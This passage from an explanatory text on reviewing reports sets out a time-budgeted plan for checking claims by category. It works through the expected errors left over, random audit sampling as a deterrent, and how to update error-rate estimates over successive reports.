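| Central | 20 | 1 | 10% | 5 | 0.020 | 100 |
| Deadlines and instructions | 5 | 1 | 5% | 5 | 0.010 | 25 |
| Checkable by software | 30 | 0.1 | 5% | 0.5 | 0.010 | 15 |
| Other background | 45 | 0.1 | 5% | 5 | 0.001 | 20 |

1. Spend 20 minutes labelling the claims and marking any that a reader might act on.
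2. Run the software on everything it can check. The 15 minutes are for examining about three flags by hand.
3. Check all 20 central claims and all five deadlines and instructions against their sources.
4. Use the last 20 minutes to check four of the 45 background claims, drawn at random after the writer has handed in the report.

If each of these checks catches 90% of errors, about 2.4 false claims remain on average, with a total harm of 0.45. The ordinary review in the earlier example would leave 3.2 false claims and a total harm of 0.84. The plan's advantage depends on the assumed 90%, so a reviewer should test that figure with planted errors.

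About 85% of the remaining errors are in the ordinary background claims, but these errors cause less than half of the remaining harm. The four random checks prevent very little harm directly. They mainly measure the error rate and give the writer a reason to verify every claim. Each background claim has a 9% chance of being selected, so if verifying one takes 5 minutes, a penalty will deter the writer from skipping it only if it is equivalent to about an hour of work.

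If any of the four turns out to be wrong, the reviewer should check other claims of the same type or from the same source. At least one of the four will be wrong in about one report in five if the error rate is 5%, and in about three in five if it is 20%.

After 15 reports, the reviewer will have sampled 60 background claims. If none was wrong, the error rate in such claims is probably no higher than about 5%. If six were wrong, the best estimate is 10%, twice what the plan assumed. Checking background by hand would then be worth twice as much, though its priority of 0.002 would still be well below that of every other group in the table.
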